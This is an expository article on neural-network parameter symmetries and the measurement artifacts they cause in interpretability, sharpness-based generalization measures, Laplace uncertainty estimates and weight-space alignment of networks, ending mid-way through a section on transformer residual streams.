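# Separating Symmetry Artifacts from Causal Structure in Neural Networks

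## Networks that compute the same function with different weights

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. In nearly all common designs, many other settings of the weights, often infinitely many, give exactly the same output as the trained weights for every possible input. People who only use the network can ignore this, but it matters to researchers studying how the network works, because two networks with identical behaviour may be quite different inside, and some measurements will give different results on the two.

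Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the algebra of these equivalent weight settings in *On the Algebraic Structure of Feedforward Network Weight Spaces* (1990). Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen then worked out the geometry of the settings for one common type of network in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (1993). They were interested in training, because a search needs to cover only a small part of the weight space if most of it consists of copies.

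### Units, layers and representations

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, called an incoming weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The weights that later units apply to this activation are the unit's outgoing weights. A standard nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged.

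Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. A network with one hidden layer and no biases computes f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x), where each row of the matrix W₁ holds one hidden unit's incoming weights and the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. If a researcher runs a set of inputs through the network and writes down the hidden activations, the result is a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. That matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs. (Some papers write it the other way round, with units as rows.)

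*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its activations and weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists assumptions that many researchers in the field work from: activations encode the variables of some computation, successive layers combine those variables in structured circuits, and the circuits amount to algorithms that people can at least partly describe. To support causal claims, researchers use interventions, in which they set an internal activation to a chosen value and observe how the output changes.

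All of this assumes that the weights and activations inside one layer reveal something about the network's overall computation. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) state this assumption and question it, because the function a network computes leaves much of its internal structure undetermined. The simplest example involves a single unit.

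### Rescaling one unit and swapping two

Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weight 1, outgoing weight 2 and no bias. For the input 3, its activation is 3 and it contributes 6 to the output. If the incoming weight is instead 20 and the outgoing weight is 0.1, the activation for the same input is 60, but the contribution is still 6. For the input −2, both versions have activation 0 and contribute 0. The two versions make the same contribution to the output for every input.

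This works because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive number α, so dividing the outgoing weight by α cancels the factor. If the unit has a bias, the bias needs the same factor as the incoming weights so that the unit still switches on at the same input. A negative factor changes the function. With weights −1 and −2, for example, the unit contributes 0 at the input 3 and −4 at the input −2. In a larger layer, each unit can have its own positive factor αₖ. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) gives the general rule as multiplying row k of W₁ by αₖ and dividing column k of W₂ by αₖ.

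Now suppose the layer has a second unit. Unit A keeps the weights 1 and 2, and unit B has incoming weight −1 and outgoing weight 3. If the two units swap places, each taking its incoming and outgoing weights along, the next layer receives the same total because the same two contributions are added in a different order. In matrix form, let P be a matrix that reorders the units and Pᵀ the matrix that restores their original order. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result, and W₂Pᵀ ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x).

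The representation changes all the same. The table gives the activations of the two units, in order of position, for three inputs.

| Input | Original network | Unit A rescaled by 20 | Units A and B swapped | Output of all three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0) | (60, 0) | (0, 3) | 6 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (20, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| −2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 6 |

### Symmetry, group, orbit and invariant

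A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output unchanged for every input. In symbols, f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all x, where θ is the full list of weights, f(θ, x) is the output on input x, and g·θ is the weights after the change g. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also requires the equation to hold for all θ, which excludes changes that preserve the output only at particular weights.

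Such changes form a group, which in mathematics is a set with a way of combining any two members into a third. How a longer combination is bracketed makes no difference, one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. For example, rescaling a unit by 20 and then by 3 is the same as rescaling it by 60, rescaling by 1/20 undoes rescaling by 20, and swapping two units twice restores the original. Because every change can be undone, the weight settings divide into non-overlapping families, each made up of settings that these changes turn into one another.

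Each family is an orbit, meaning the set of all weight settings that parameter symmetries can turn into one another. Rescaling the single ReLU unit produces every pair (α, 2/α) with α positive, and these pairs trace one branch of a hyperbola. When units A and B can both be rescaled, the orbit is a two-dimensional surface. Swapping the units adds a second surface that does not touch the first, so continuous rescaling cannot move the weights from one to the other.

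An invariant is a quantity that has the same value everywhere on an orbit. The product of the single unit's incoming and outgoing weights is invariant; for example, 1 × 2 and 20 × 0.1 both equal 2. In the two-unit layer, the products are 2 for unit A and −3 for unit B. The unordered pair of products is invariant, but the product at the first position is not, because swapping the units changes it from 2 to −3.

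So a claim of invariance holds only for the symmetries that were checked. Chen and colleagues studied networks whose nonlinearity is tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and showed that the equivalent copies of an optimal weight setting all lie on one sphere around the origin. The sum of all squared weights is therefore the same for every copy. In a ReLU network, rescaling can change this sum, which rises from 5 to 400.01 for the single unit.

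### The standard symmetries

The survey by Zhao and colleagues collects the symmetries of common network parts. The main ones are these.

| Symmetry | Where it holds | Change to the weights | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Layers that apply one nonlinearity to each unit separately | Permute the units along with their incoming and outgoing weights | A sum does not depend on the order of its terms |
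| Positive rescaling | ReLU and its close relatives | Multiply a unit's incoming weights by α > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by α | ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) |
| Sign flip | tanh | Reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a unit | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) |
| Invertible linear map | Two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them | Multiply the first weight matrix by an invertible matrix G and the second by its inverse: GW₁ and W₂G⁻¹ | G⁻¹G is the identity |
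| Constant shift | Weights that feed a softmax | Add the same vector to the weights behind every score | All scores move by the same amount, which cancels |

Softmax, in the last row, turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Larger networks also have the symmetries of their parts. For example, the attention layers of transformers, the design behind current language models, have several symmetries of the invertible-map kind.

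Discrete symmetries alone let a huge number of weight settings compute the same function. A layer of H units has H! orderings, and if they are tanh units, it also has 2ᴴ combinations of signs. Reed and Marks (1999) calculate in *Neural Smithing* that ten hidden tanh units give 3.7 billion equivalent weight settings. If the network has more than one hidden layer, the counts for each layer multiply.

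A linear layer allows any invertible map, while a ReLU layer allows only reorderings combined with positive rescalings. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace this difference to the nonlinearity. They look for invertible matrices A that, applied before the nonlinearity, have the same effect as some invertible matrix B applied after it. The next layer's weights can then absorb the inverse of B, so the network still computes the same function.

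A rotation before ReLU cannot always be replaced by a matrix after it. Suppose two units have the sums (1, −1) for one input and (1, −5) for another. ReLU turns both into (1, 0). If we first rotate the sums by 45 degrees, ReLU gives about (1.41, 0) for the first input and (4.24, 0) for the second. No matrix applied after ReLU can map (1, 0) to both of these points.

Godfrey and colleagues also took a small trained image classifier, transformed the weights in front of one nonlinearity, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 more epochs. After retraining, the network had lost much less accuracy if the transformation was a random reordering and rescaling than if it was a random rotation.

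Their list covers only linear maps, so it misses a few symmetries for some nonlinearities. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, it contains only reorderings. Reed and Marks point out that sigmoid units also allow sign flips if the biases in the next layer are adjusted, because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z).

Whether the table is complete depends on the network. According to Reed and Marks, Héctor Sussmann showed in 1992 that the function computed by a tanh network with one hidden layer determines its weights up to reorderings and sign flips, provided that no unit can be removed without affecting the output. This answered a question raised by Hecht-Nielsen. ReLU networks can have equivalent weights that these symmetries and rescaling don't account for. Zhao and colleagues give the example of one unit computing ReLU(ax + b). When a = 0, the unit outputs zero for every x whether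 b is 0 or −1, yet no rescaling turns 0 into −1. Units that duplicate or cancel one another allow further possibilities. For network parameter spaces in general, *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) lists the existence and number of symmetries among the open questions. An orbit built from the table may therefore be smaller than the full set of weights that compute a function, and a quantity unchanged by reordering and rescaling may still differ between two networks with identical behaviour.

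The symmetries come from a network's design and don't depend on what it has learned. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* by building networks without them. In one construction, they fixed some of each unit's incoming weights at constant values, in a different pattern for every unit, so that no two units were interchangeable. They proved that this removes the reordering symmetry and that such networks can still approximate the usual range of functions to any desired accuracy.

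Training an ordinary network ends at one point of the orbit, and Nurisso and colleagues describe what constrains that point for ReLU layers under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. For each hidden unit, the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights never changes. For the weights 1 and 2 that difference is −3, and for 20 and 0.1 it is 399.99, so gradient flow that passes through one setting can never reach the other. Real training takes finite steps, so the difference can change, but the scale of a unit's weights still carries traces of where training started and how it ran, neither of which is determined by the network's function.

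### Symmetries of data, and changes that only the training set hides

A photograph of a cat rotated by ten degrees is still a photograph of a cat. This is a symmetry of the data, and a given network may or may not respect it, so someone has to check whether the network gives the same answer for both pictures. A parameter symmetry changes the weights instead of the inputs, and algebra guarantees that the network's output stays the same for any picture. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) accordingly treats weight symmetries as independent of both the data and the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

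Parameter symmetries are easy to confuse with weight changes that preserve only the loss on the training set. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(x − 5), has outgoing weight 2, and every training input is below 5. The unit's activation is zero throughout training, so raising the outgoing weight to 2,000 doesn't change the training loss. But at the input 7, the unit's contribution rises from 4 to 4,000. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how large networks have an astronomical number of weight settings that fit the training examples perfectly but give very different outputs everywhere else.

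The terminology in the literature is confusing. Zhao and colleagues use "parameter space symmetry" broadly, for parameter changes that preserve the loss. They call the strict kind, which preserves the output on every input, a "functional neural network symmetry". A "functional loss symmetry" preserves the loss on every input but may change the function. For example, if a loss depends only on the dot products between pairs of outputs, rotating all the outputs together changes them but not the loss.

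The strict sense of "the same function" is the useful one for interpretability. If two networks differ only by a parameter symmetry, they behave identically, so their internal differences can't explain any difference in behaviour. Networks that merely have equal training loss may compute different functions, and an internal difference between them may then be what a safety researcher is looking for, not an artifact of how the networks are parameterized.

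### Symmetry artifacts

A symmetry artifact is a measured result that changes, or could change, under a parameter symmetry alone. The definition includes results that could change because a researcher usually has only one network and never applies the symmetry. Suppose that network is the rescaled one above. Its first unit has a maximum activation of 60 and its second a maximum of 2, but in the original network, which produces the same outputs, the maxima are 3 and 2. The conclusion that the first unit dominates the layer would therefore be a symmetry artifact, even though the measurement is accurate. By contrast, rescaling or swapping the units does not change the finding that the layer has one unit active only for positive inputs and another active only for negative inputs.

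Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, produced a related effect in trained networks. In one experiment, Cain took a small network that classifies handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden activations by an invertible matrix, and multiplied the final layer's weights by the inverse, which left all predictions unchanged. Cain then compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two rows of the representation). The average overlap, measured as shared entries divided by distinct entries across both lists, was 0.72. Cain reads this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, but that overstates the change, because with lists of ten this overlap means that between one and two neighbours were new.

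Cain's matrix acts after the hidden layer's nonlinearity, and adjusting a ReLU layer's incoming weights cannot in general produce the transformed activations. The experiment in effect inserts an extra linear layer, so it shows an artifact for networks that have such a layer. But rescaling alone can change angles in a ReLU layer. If two inputs have activations (1, 1) and (1, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.71. Rescaling the first unit by 20 raises it to 0.999.

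How much of interpretability this threatens depends on which symmetries a layer has. Cosma Shalizi (2023), in the notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, argues that if unit 37 of a network represents a particular grandmother's face, but equivalent networks exist in which no single unit does, then finding the face in one unit is an accident of initialization. Shalizi suspected that nonlinear networks have a freedom resembling rotation. The worry is justified for linear layers, since an invertible map can spread one unit's activations over many units. The result of Godfrey and colleagues counts against it for ReLU layers, where reordering and rescaling can change the face unit's position and the size of its activations but leave it a single unit. The unit's number and the strength of its response are therefore artifacts, but the fact that a single unit responds to the face is not, at least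 under the symmetries in the table.

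## How rescaling and reordering neurons distort measurements on weights

Some measurements use only the weights and the loss. Two examples are how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a trained solution, and how far apart two trained networks are in weight space. Rescaling changes the first measurement, and both rescaling and reordering change the second. Researchers have spent years trying to repair both measurements, so there is good evidence on how much it helps to make them invariant.

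### The flat-minima hypothesis

A network generalizes well if it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for the flat-minima hypothesis, which holds that, among the many weight settings that fit the training examples, those that generalize best tend to lie in flat regions of the loss, where a small move in any direction barely raises it. One reason to believe this is that weights in a flat region need less precision to write down, and a shorter description suggests less overfitting. Another is that the loss on new data resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a small shift barely raises the loss where it is flat.

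Experiments seemed to support this. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) recounts that earlier studies had linked sharper minima to worse test results on small image datasets, and that training methods designed to seek flat regions had improved generalization.

To test the hypothesis, researchers have used several measures of flatness. One is the volume of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays below some threshold. Others come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its diagonal entries are the curvatures along the individual weights, its trace is the sum of those curvatures, and its largest eigenvalue is the greatest curvature in any direction. Another measure is the largest rise in the loss within a fixed distance of the minimum.

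### The argument from rescaling

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, argued that none of these numbers can explain generalization as it stands. Their argument has three premises:

1. How well a network generalizes depends only on the function it computes.
2. Rescaling the units of a ReLU network leaves that function unchanged.
3. Rescaling can make a minimum as sharp as one likes, by the usual measures of sharpness.

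So for every minimum that generalizes well, there is another that generalizes exactly as well and is arbitrarily sharp. A low value of such a sharpness measure therefore can't be the reason a network generalizes.

The first premise is true almost by definition, since test error depends only on outputs. The second follows from the algebra of ReLU and extends to other nonlinearities. According to *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), it holds whenever σ(ct) = cᵖσ(t) for every positive c, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weight by cᵖ then preserves the output. The third premise needs a calculation.

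Take one ReLU unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, both positive, and one training example with input 1 and target 1. The output is ab, and half the squared error is L = (ab − 1)²/2. Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum with zero loss, and all these pairs compute the same function. At such a minimum, the second derivative of L is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, so the trace of the Hessian is a² + b². (The mixed derivative is 1, which makes one eigenvalue zero, along the orbit, and the other a² + b². The trace and the largest eigenvalue are therefore the same number here.)

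| Weights (a, b) | Output for input 1 | Trace of the Hessian | Loss after adding 0.1 to b | Loss after raising b by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The second setting is fifty times sharper than the first when sharpness is measured by the trace. As the fourth column shows, this is because adding 0.1 to a weight of 0.1 doubles it, while adding 0.1 to a weight of 1 increases it by only 10%.

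The largest rise in loss within a fixed distance also depends on how the weights are scaled. Within a distance of 0.1 from (1, 1), the loss never exceeds about 0.011. Moving the same distance from (10, 0.1) can reach (10, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 0.5. Dinh and colleagues use the same method in their general proof. They shrink one layer until its weights are no larger than the allowed distance and enlarge the other layer to compensate, so the neighbourhood contains a network that ignores its input.

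The volume measure fails differently, by making all minima equally flat. In the example, the loss is below a small threshold in a strip between two curves, ab = 1 − s and ab = 1 + s. At each a, the strip has height 2s/a, and adding up these heights over all positive a gives an infinite area. Both minima lie in this strip, so the measure can't rank them. Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero.

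Requiring only that most directions be flat doesn't help much in deeper networks. Rescaling whole layers can push all but at most n of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues above any chosen bound, where n is the number of weights in the smallest layer. The only measure Dinh and colleagues could not break by rescaling was a version of the largest rise limited to directions in a random subspace. Even that one fails under weight normalization, a common way of writing weights as w = s·v/‖v‖, because the length of v can take any value without affecting the network.

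The argument doesn't rule out a weaker form of the hypothesis, and Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima that training had found, the flatter ones tended to generalize better. Training doesn't visit all points of an orbit equally. The conserved quantity that Nurisso and colleagues described ties the end point of training to the starting weights, so networks trained with the same recipe may have similar scales, which may make it meaningful to compare their flatness. If so, flatness would correlate with generalization within that recipe, but the correlation could disappear across different recipes.

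### Measuring sharpness without the scale

The last column of the table suggests a fix, since the two settings give the same loss when each perturbation is proportional to the weight it changes. Kwon and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind, called adaptive sharpness, in 2021. For small perturbations, its average-case form is proportional to the sum of all the curvatures, each multiplied by the square of its weight. In the example this is a²b² + b²a² = 2(ab)², which equals 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Rescaling multiplies a weight by α and divides its curvature by α², so the product of the curvature and the squared weight stays the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove this invariance for perturbations of any size by showing that each perturbation of the rescaled network has a counterpart in the original with the same relative size and the same effect on the loss.

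Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, instead use the smallest Hessian trace that rescaling can produce. For D layers without biases, this equals D times the geometric mean of the layers' separate traces. In the example, the two layers have traces b² and a², so the minimum sharpness is 2√(a²b²) = 2ab = 2, again the same at both points. In a test on handwritten digits with partly shuffled labels, the measure rose and fell with the gap between training and test accuracy about as closely as an earlier invariant measure did.

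Ibayashi and colleagues minimize sharpness only over rescalings that multiply a whole layer by one factor. ReLU allows a separate factor for each unit, so their measure can still depend on how individual units are scaled. Suppose a network has two hidden units and loss L = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 2)²/2, with all four weights equal to 1. The minimum sharpness is 4. Rescaling only the first unit, to a₁ = 10 and b₁ = 0.1, raises it to 20.2 without changing the function. The adaptive sum of weighted curvatures is 4 in both cases.

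### Changing coordinates and moving along an orbit

Dinh and colleagues also objected more broadly that the loss surface depends on which numbers a researcher uses to describe the network. If someone records a/10 in place of a, the curvature in that direction becomes 100 times larger, even though the network is unchanged. With more elaborate changes of coordinates, a researcher can make one minimum flatter and another sharper almost at will.

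*Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) summarizes a good reply to this objection from Kristiadi and colleagues (2023), who pointed out that the ambiguity comes from an assumption that usually goes unstated. Curvature compares a rise in the loss with the length of a step, so it needs a rule for measuring lengths, called a metric. The plain Hessian trace uses the rule that a step of 0.1 has the same length for every weight. If a researcher translates this rule into the new coordinates along with everything else, flatness stays the same.

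Let G be the matrix of the metric and H the Hessian, and define sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H. A change of coordinates with derivative matrix J turns H into JᵀHJ at a minimum and G into JᵀGJ. Then G⁻¹H becomes J⁻¹(G⁻¹H)J, which has the same trace.

This settles the objection about coordinates but not the one about rescaling. A change of coordinates gives the same network a new description, while rescaling moves to a different point in weight space. If G is the identity matrix in the original coordinates, the values at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are 2 and 100.01, and they stay the same in any other coordinates if the translation is done correctly. To get the same value at both points, the rule for measuring length must be invariant under rescaling. One such rule divides each step by the size of the weight, so that G has 1/a² and 1/b² on its diagonal. The trace of G⁻¹H is then 2 everywhere on the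 orbit, which is the adaptive measure again.

### Invariant sharpness and generalization

If the arbitrary scale were the only problem, adaptive sharpness should predict generalization well. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on networks much larger than those in earlier studies. They ranked the networks by adaptive sharpness and by test error, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the flat-minima hypothesis is right, the correlation should be clearly positive.

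Sharpness did not reliably predict higher test error in any of three sets of models. The first set contained 56 vision transformers, trained from scratch on the large image collection ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. The second set contained 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, which other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness didn't predict which of these had the lowest test error, and the flatter models did consistently worse on altered images such as sketches. The third set contained 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. Their errors on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation with sharpness did not exceed 0.04.

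Size and architecture might have explained this, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 vision transformers and 200 ResNets (a standard convolutional design) on the small dataset CIFAR-10. They kept the networks with at most 1% training error and tried 12 definitions of sharpness. The ResNets showed a strong positive correlation within groups that used the same data augmentation. Across all groups, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the researchers first normalized the outputs. Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. Large steps help a network trained from scratch but can damage a pretrained one, which may be why the sign of the correlation changes between settings.

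Diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly, help explain the failure. Each input has its own pair of weights, u and v, and the prediction depends only on their product β = uv. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, with a suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of β, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Both measures are invariant to rescaling u and v in ways that preserve β, but they can disagree about which solution is flatter. β = (3, 0, 0) is flatter than β = (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) by the average-case measure (3 versus 4.5), but sharper by the worst-case measure (3 versus 1.5). Which solution generalizes better depends on whether few or many inputs matter in the real data, and this can't be determined from the network's symmetries.

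Da Silva and colleagues suspected that adaptive sharpness also misses some symmetries of transformers. Inside an attention head, two weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so any invertible matrix can mix their inner dimensions without changing the output, as with two linear layers. For example, suppose the output is the dot product of two vectors g and h, with target 1. At g = h = (1, 0), the adaptive sum of weighted curvatures is 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees leaves the output at 1 but lowers the sum to 1.

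Da Silva and colleagues therefore built a measure, geodesic sharpness, from a metric that accounts for this mixing. They compared it with the generalization gap, the difference between test and training error.

| Networks | Correlation with adaptive sharpness | Correlation with geodesic sharpness (two metrics) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
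| 35 BERT models | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

The correlations are stronger in every row, so uncorrected symmetries had been hiding a real relationship. But the direction of the relationship varies, with flatter BERT models generalizing better and flatter CLIP models generalizing worse. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the measure's use for prediction. A measure must be invariant to describe the function, but invariance alone doesn't make it a good predictor.

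### Error bars that depend on scale

Some estimates of a network's uncertainty also depend on curvature. The Laplace approximation treats the trained weights as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution that is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply and wide where it is flat. The spread of predictions across this distribution gives the error bars. The method also needs a prior, an initial assumption that weights lie near zero, and a number λ sets the strength of that assumption. Researchers often choose the λ that maximizes the evidence, an estimate of how probable the model makes the training data.

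Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that this procedure gives different answers for the same function. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the evidence is

log p(data | w) − ½ log |C + λI| + (D/2) log λ − (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where C is a curvature matrix, I the identity matrix and D the number of weights. Rescaling leaves the first term alone but changes both C and the squared length ‖w‖², while λI stays fixed.

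For the one-unit example with noise variance 1, their formula gives λ = (−q + √(q² + 4))/2, where q = a² + b² is also the Hessian trace. The chosen λ is 0.41 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1). The variance of the prediction at input 1 is q/(q + λ), which is 0.83 at the first point and almost exactly 1 at the second.

Pal and Rai then rescaled a small trained image classifier in 20 random ways. The chosen λ varied by a factor of up to 4.1, and the probability assigned to a class for the same image differed by up to 0.26. They also retrained the network from scratch several times, and the standard deviation of log λ was 0.016 across the retrained networks, compared with 0.356 across the rescaled copies. Retraining with a fixed recipe seems to produce similar scales each time, so a researcher who never changes the recipe may not notice the problem.

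Comparing models with different scales is riskier. Pal and Rai compared networks with 64 and 128 units per layer. After correction for scale, the evidence favoured the narrower network. When they rescaled the narrow network strongly and the wide one only slightly, the standard method favoured the wide network in all 400 comparisons.

Pal and Rai's correction moves every network to a standard point on its orbit before fitting the approximation. One option is to rescale each unit until its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length, which turns (10, 0.1) into (1, 1). Another is to give all incoming weights length 1. Each option removes the variation but gives different error bars, so they use the evidence to choose among them. In one convolutional network, the correction reduced the calibration error from 0.248 to 0.130. It made little difference to ResNets that were already well balanced,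 and it does not apply directly to layers followed by normalization, which have different symmetries.

### Distances and loss barriers between networks

Reordering has no effect on the sharpness measures above, because it only changes the order in which they add up or compare the same curvatures. It does affect comparisons between the weights of two networks. For example, the two-unit layer from the previous section has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (2, 3). Swapping the units changes these to (−1, 1) and (3, 2). The distance between the original and swapped weights is √10, or about 3.2, although they compute the same function.

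Averaging the two networks' weights gives incoming weights of (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every input, while both original networks output 6, 2 and 6 for the inputs 3, 1 and −2. If those outputs are the targets and the loss is half the mean squared error, the loss is 0 for both originals and 12.7 for the average. The loss barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss along the straight line between their weights exceeds a linear interpolation of the losses at the ends. Here the barrier is 12.7, and all of it is a symmetry artifact.

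Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero. Chijiwa (2023) recounts in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* that networks tend to have this property if they share their initial weights and the early order of their training data, while networks with different initial weights generally don't. Rahim Entezari and colleagues found in 2021 that suitably reordering neurons could connect even networks with different initial weights. They conjectured that independently trained networks will usually have no barrier between them after such reordering. If they are right, most of the apparent separation between trained networks comes from the arbitrary numbering of their neurons.

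Testing the conjecture requires finding the right reordering, and there are too many to try them all. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ orderings, and two such layers together have about 10¹⁷⁸.

### Matching the units of two networks

Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues developed an efficient search, known as Git Re-Basin. The version that Chijiwa describes looks for the reordering of the first network that brings its weights closest to those of the second:

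1. Start with some ordering of every hidden layer and pick one layer to improve.
2. For each pair of units, one from each network, add the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights, using the current orderings of the neighbouring layers.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total score. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly.
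4. Move to another layer and repeat until no pairing changes.

Maximizing the score is the same as minimizing the distance, because reordering doesn't change the length of either weight vector. In the two-unit example, keeping the current order gives a score of 10 and swapping gives 15, so the algorithm swaps the units, and the distance falls from √10 to zero.

Chijiwa reports that Ainsworth and colleagues confirmed, in modern architectures, the effect that Entezari's group had seen. The search improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, so it can stop at an arrangement that no single-layer change can improve but that is not the best overall. It also uses no data, and the closest weights need not give the lowest barrier.

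Reordering also does not correct for differences in scale. Suppose two networks each have one unit, with incoming and outgoing weights of (1, 2) in the first and (20, 0.1) in the second. There is nothing to reorder, and both networks output 6 for the input 3, but the network at their midpoint, (10.5, 1.05), outputs about 33. Pal and Rai's retraining results suggest that scale differences matter less between networks trained with the same recipe than between networks trained with different ones.

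Chijiwa tested a stronger idea, that reordering can align the whole course of training. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, he proved that some reordering makes the initial gradients of two random networks nearly equal if the layer is wide enough, because a wide layer contains so many random units that each has a close counterpart in the other network. Wider networks also aligned better in experiments. In modern architectures the alignment was weak or broke down after a few hundred training steps, though weight changes transferred from one network to another still gave useful accuracy before any further training. Reordering therefore explains part of the difference between independent training runs, and how much it explains depends on width and architecture.

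If interchangeable units cause the barriers, as the conjecture holds, networks without such units should have low barriers even without matching. Lim and colleagues independently trained pairs of their reduced-symmetry networks and observed linear mode connectivity without alignment. This supports the conjecture, but the weights they fixed to remove the symmetry are part of the architecture, so both networks in a pair share them. Shared initial weights also tend to produce linear connectivity, so some of the effect may come from the shared fixed weights.

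### Why transformers need more than reordering

The mixing symmetry that da Silva and colleagues describe also affects distances between transformers. An attention head scores pairs of positions in a text using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and it uses the product of a second pair of matrices to compute the information it passes on. In each pair, any invertible mixing of the inner dimensions in one matrix can be undone in the other, which leaves the product unchanged. For a head with 64 inner dimensions, each pair therefore has a family of equivalent weights with 64² = 4,096 continuous degrees of freedom. Reorderings of the dimensions are isolated points in this family.

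As a result, a barrier can remain under every reordering. If g = h = (1, 0) in one network and g = h = (−1, 0) in another, the dot product is 1 in both. Averaging their weights gives zero vectors, and no reordering turns one network into the other. To align two transformers, a method must search over invertible matrices as well as orderings.

If only a distance is needed, it is simpler to compare the products of the query and key matrices, which stay the same however the inner dimensions are mixed. Da Silva and colleagues point out that the same mixing freedom exists in low-rank adapters, a popular way of fine-tuning a large model by adding the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. The size of that product measures how far fine-tuning has moved the original weights, but the size of either thin matrix alone is an artifact.

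## When a direction or an angle in activation space means something

The measurements in the previous section used a network's weights. Much interpretability research instead studies activations, particularly directions in activation space. Researchers report, for example, that true and false statements differ along one direction, or that a language model refuses requests when its activations move along another. They often treat the angle between two directions as a measure of how closely the concepts they represent are related.

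Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about what a direction or an angle means is incomplete until the researcher states which changes of coordinates would leave it true. For a transformer, that list must at least include the changes given by its parameter symmetries, which differ from one part of the network to another.

### Rotating the residual stream

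A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in a text. An embedding matrix supplies the vector's first value. Each layer reads the vector through one or more weight matrices, computes a result, and adds it back through another weight matrix. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for every possible next token.

Current models usually normalize the vector before each read. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. For a vector x with d coordinates,

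RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = αᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d),

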